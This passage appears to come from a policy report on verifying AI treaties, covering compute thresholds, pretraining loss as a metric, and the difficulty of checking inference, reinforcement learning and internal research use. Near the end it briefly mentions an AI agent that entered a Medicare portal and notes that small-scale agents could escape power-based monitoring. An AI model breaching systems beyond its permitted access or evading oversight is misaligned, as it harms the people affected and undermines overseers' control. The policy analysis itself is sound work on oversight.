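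Even at the slowest rate, governments could rely on satellites to find the site for only two and a half years. They could lower the threshold to keep up, but they would then have to monitor many more companies and universities. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the other parts of a treaty. The eight proposals they reviewed paid more attention to controlling known sites than to finding hidden ones.

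Some evidence points to slower erosion. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using public methods and data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the compute needed halved about every 13 months. However, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that many past improvements helped more in larger runs, so small experiments probably understate the gains at the frontier. Because data matters so much, a ban on research into better algorithms, like the one in the MIRI draft, would miss much of the progress unless it also covered data.

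### The faster fall in pretraining loss

The newest evidence is OpenAI's internal figures for pretraining loss. *Pretraining* is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and *loss* measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published the figures and proposed loss as a basis for shared safety standards. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed them for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, the analysis found, and by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast.

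This does not mean that compute thresholds now become obsolete seven times as fast. Loss falls when a developer uses more compute or uses it more efficiently, but only greater efficiency makes a threshold obsolete. OpenAI's data cover 13 of its own models, tested on a small set of its own code, which is a narrow basis for a general trend.

The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a less dramatic explanation, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied the research accumulated in that time all at once and quickly trained larger models. That seems plausible, and it would make much of the jump a one-off. But it would still have made a fixed threshold less useful, and more suddenly than gradual progress would have.

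If better methods now halved the required compute every four months, the 45-megawatt run would need less than 10 megawatts in under nine months. Even the Montreal Protocol took 25 months to negotiate and enter into force. A fixed compute threshold is therefore likely to stay meaningful for one or two years, possibly less than one. An agreement would need a quick way to lower the threshold, such as the Montreal Protocol's majority vote, and would also need to test what AI systems can do.

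An agreement could set its threshold by a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rather than by compute. A METR employee quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) thought loss a much better measure than compute alone, because more efficient use of compute accounts for so much of the recent acceleration in AI. But companies' scores are hard to compare, since they depend on the test text and on how each model divides text into pieces. Inspectors would also have to run unreleased models on text kept secret from developers, who could otherwise train on it.

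A loss limit also wouldn't cover what happens after pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) released Anthropic's own figures in December and noted that loss doesn't depend on *reinforcement learning*, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of general capability. A limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own.

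### Why use is harder to check than training

A large training run is one long job on thousands of connected chips, while using a model involves millions of short jobs that can run in different buildings and for different customers. A limit on training doesn't fully limit what a model can do, because a developer can improve results by letting the finished model compute for longer on each problem. Reinforcement learning is harder to tell apart from ordinary use, because much of it consists of the model attempting tasks.

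Inspectors could ask a company to record which model produced each answer, then rerun a random sample of requests to check that the answers came from an approved model. This would expose customers' private data unless the test took place in a sealed computing centre. The test would show only which model had been used. To find out whether someone was using it to plan a cyberattack or to test their own defences, inspectors would have to judge the content of the exchange and often the user's purpose.

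Internal use of AI is harder to check because there is no public product to examine. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, favours rules that restrict the compute AI companies use for research. Such rules would address AI that speeds up its own development. But research involves many small experiments, and a company could disagree with inspectors about which computing jobs count as research.

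Small-scale use may escape technical monitoring. Baker and colleagues designed most of their methods for activities that use thousands of chips for months. An agent running on 16 chips would use 0.003 percent of a 500,000-chip campus, far less than any realistic measurement error. The agent that entered the Medicare portal probably needed no more than 16 chips. OpenAI's own records revealed that breach, which a power meter would not have done, so inspectors would need access to a company's security logs to detect incidents of this kind.
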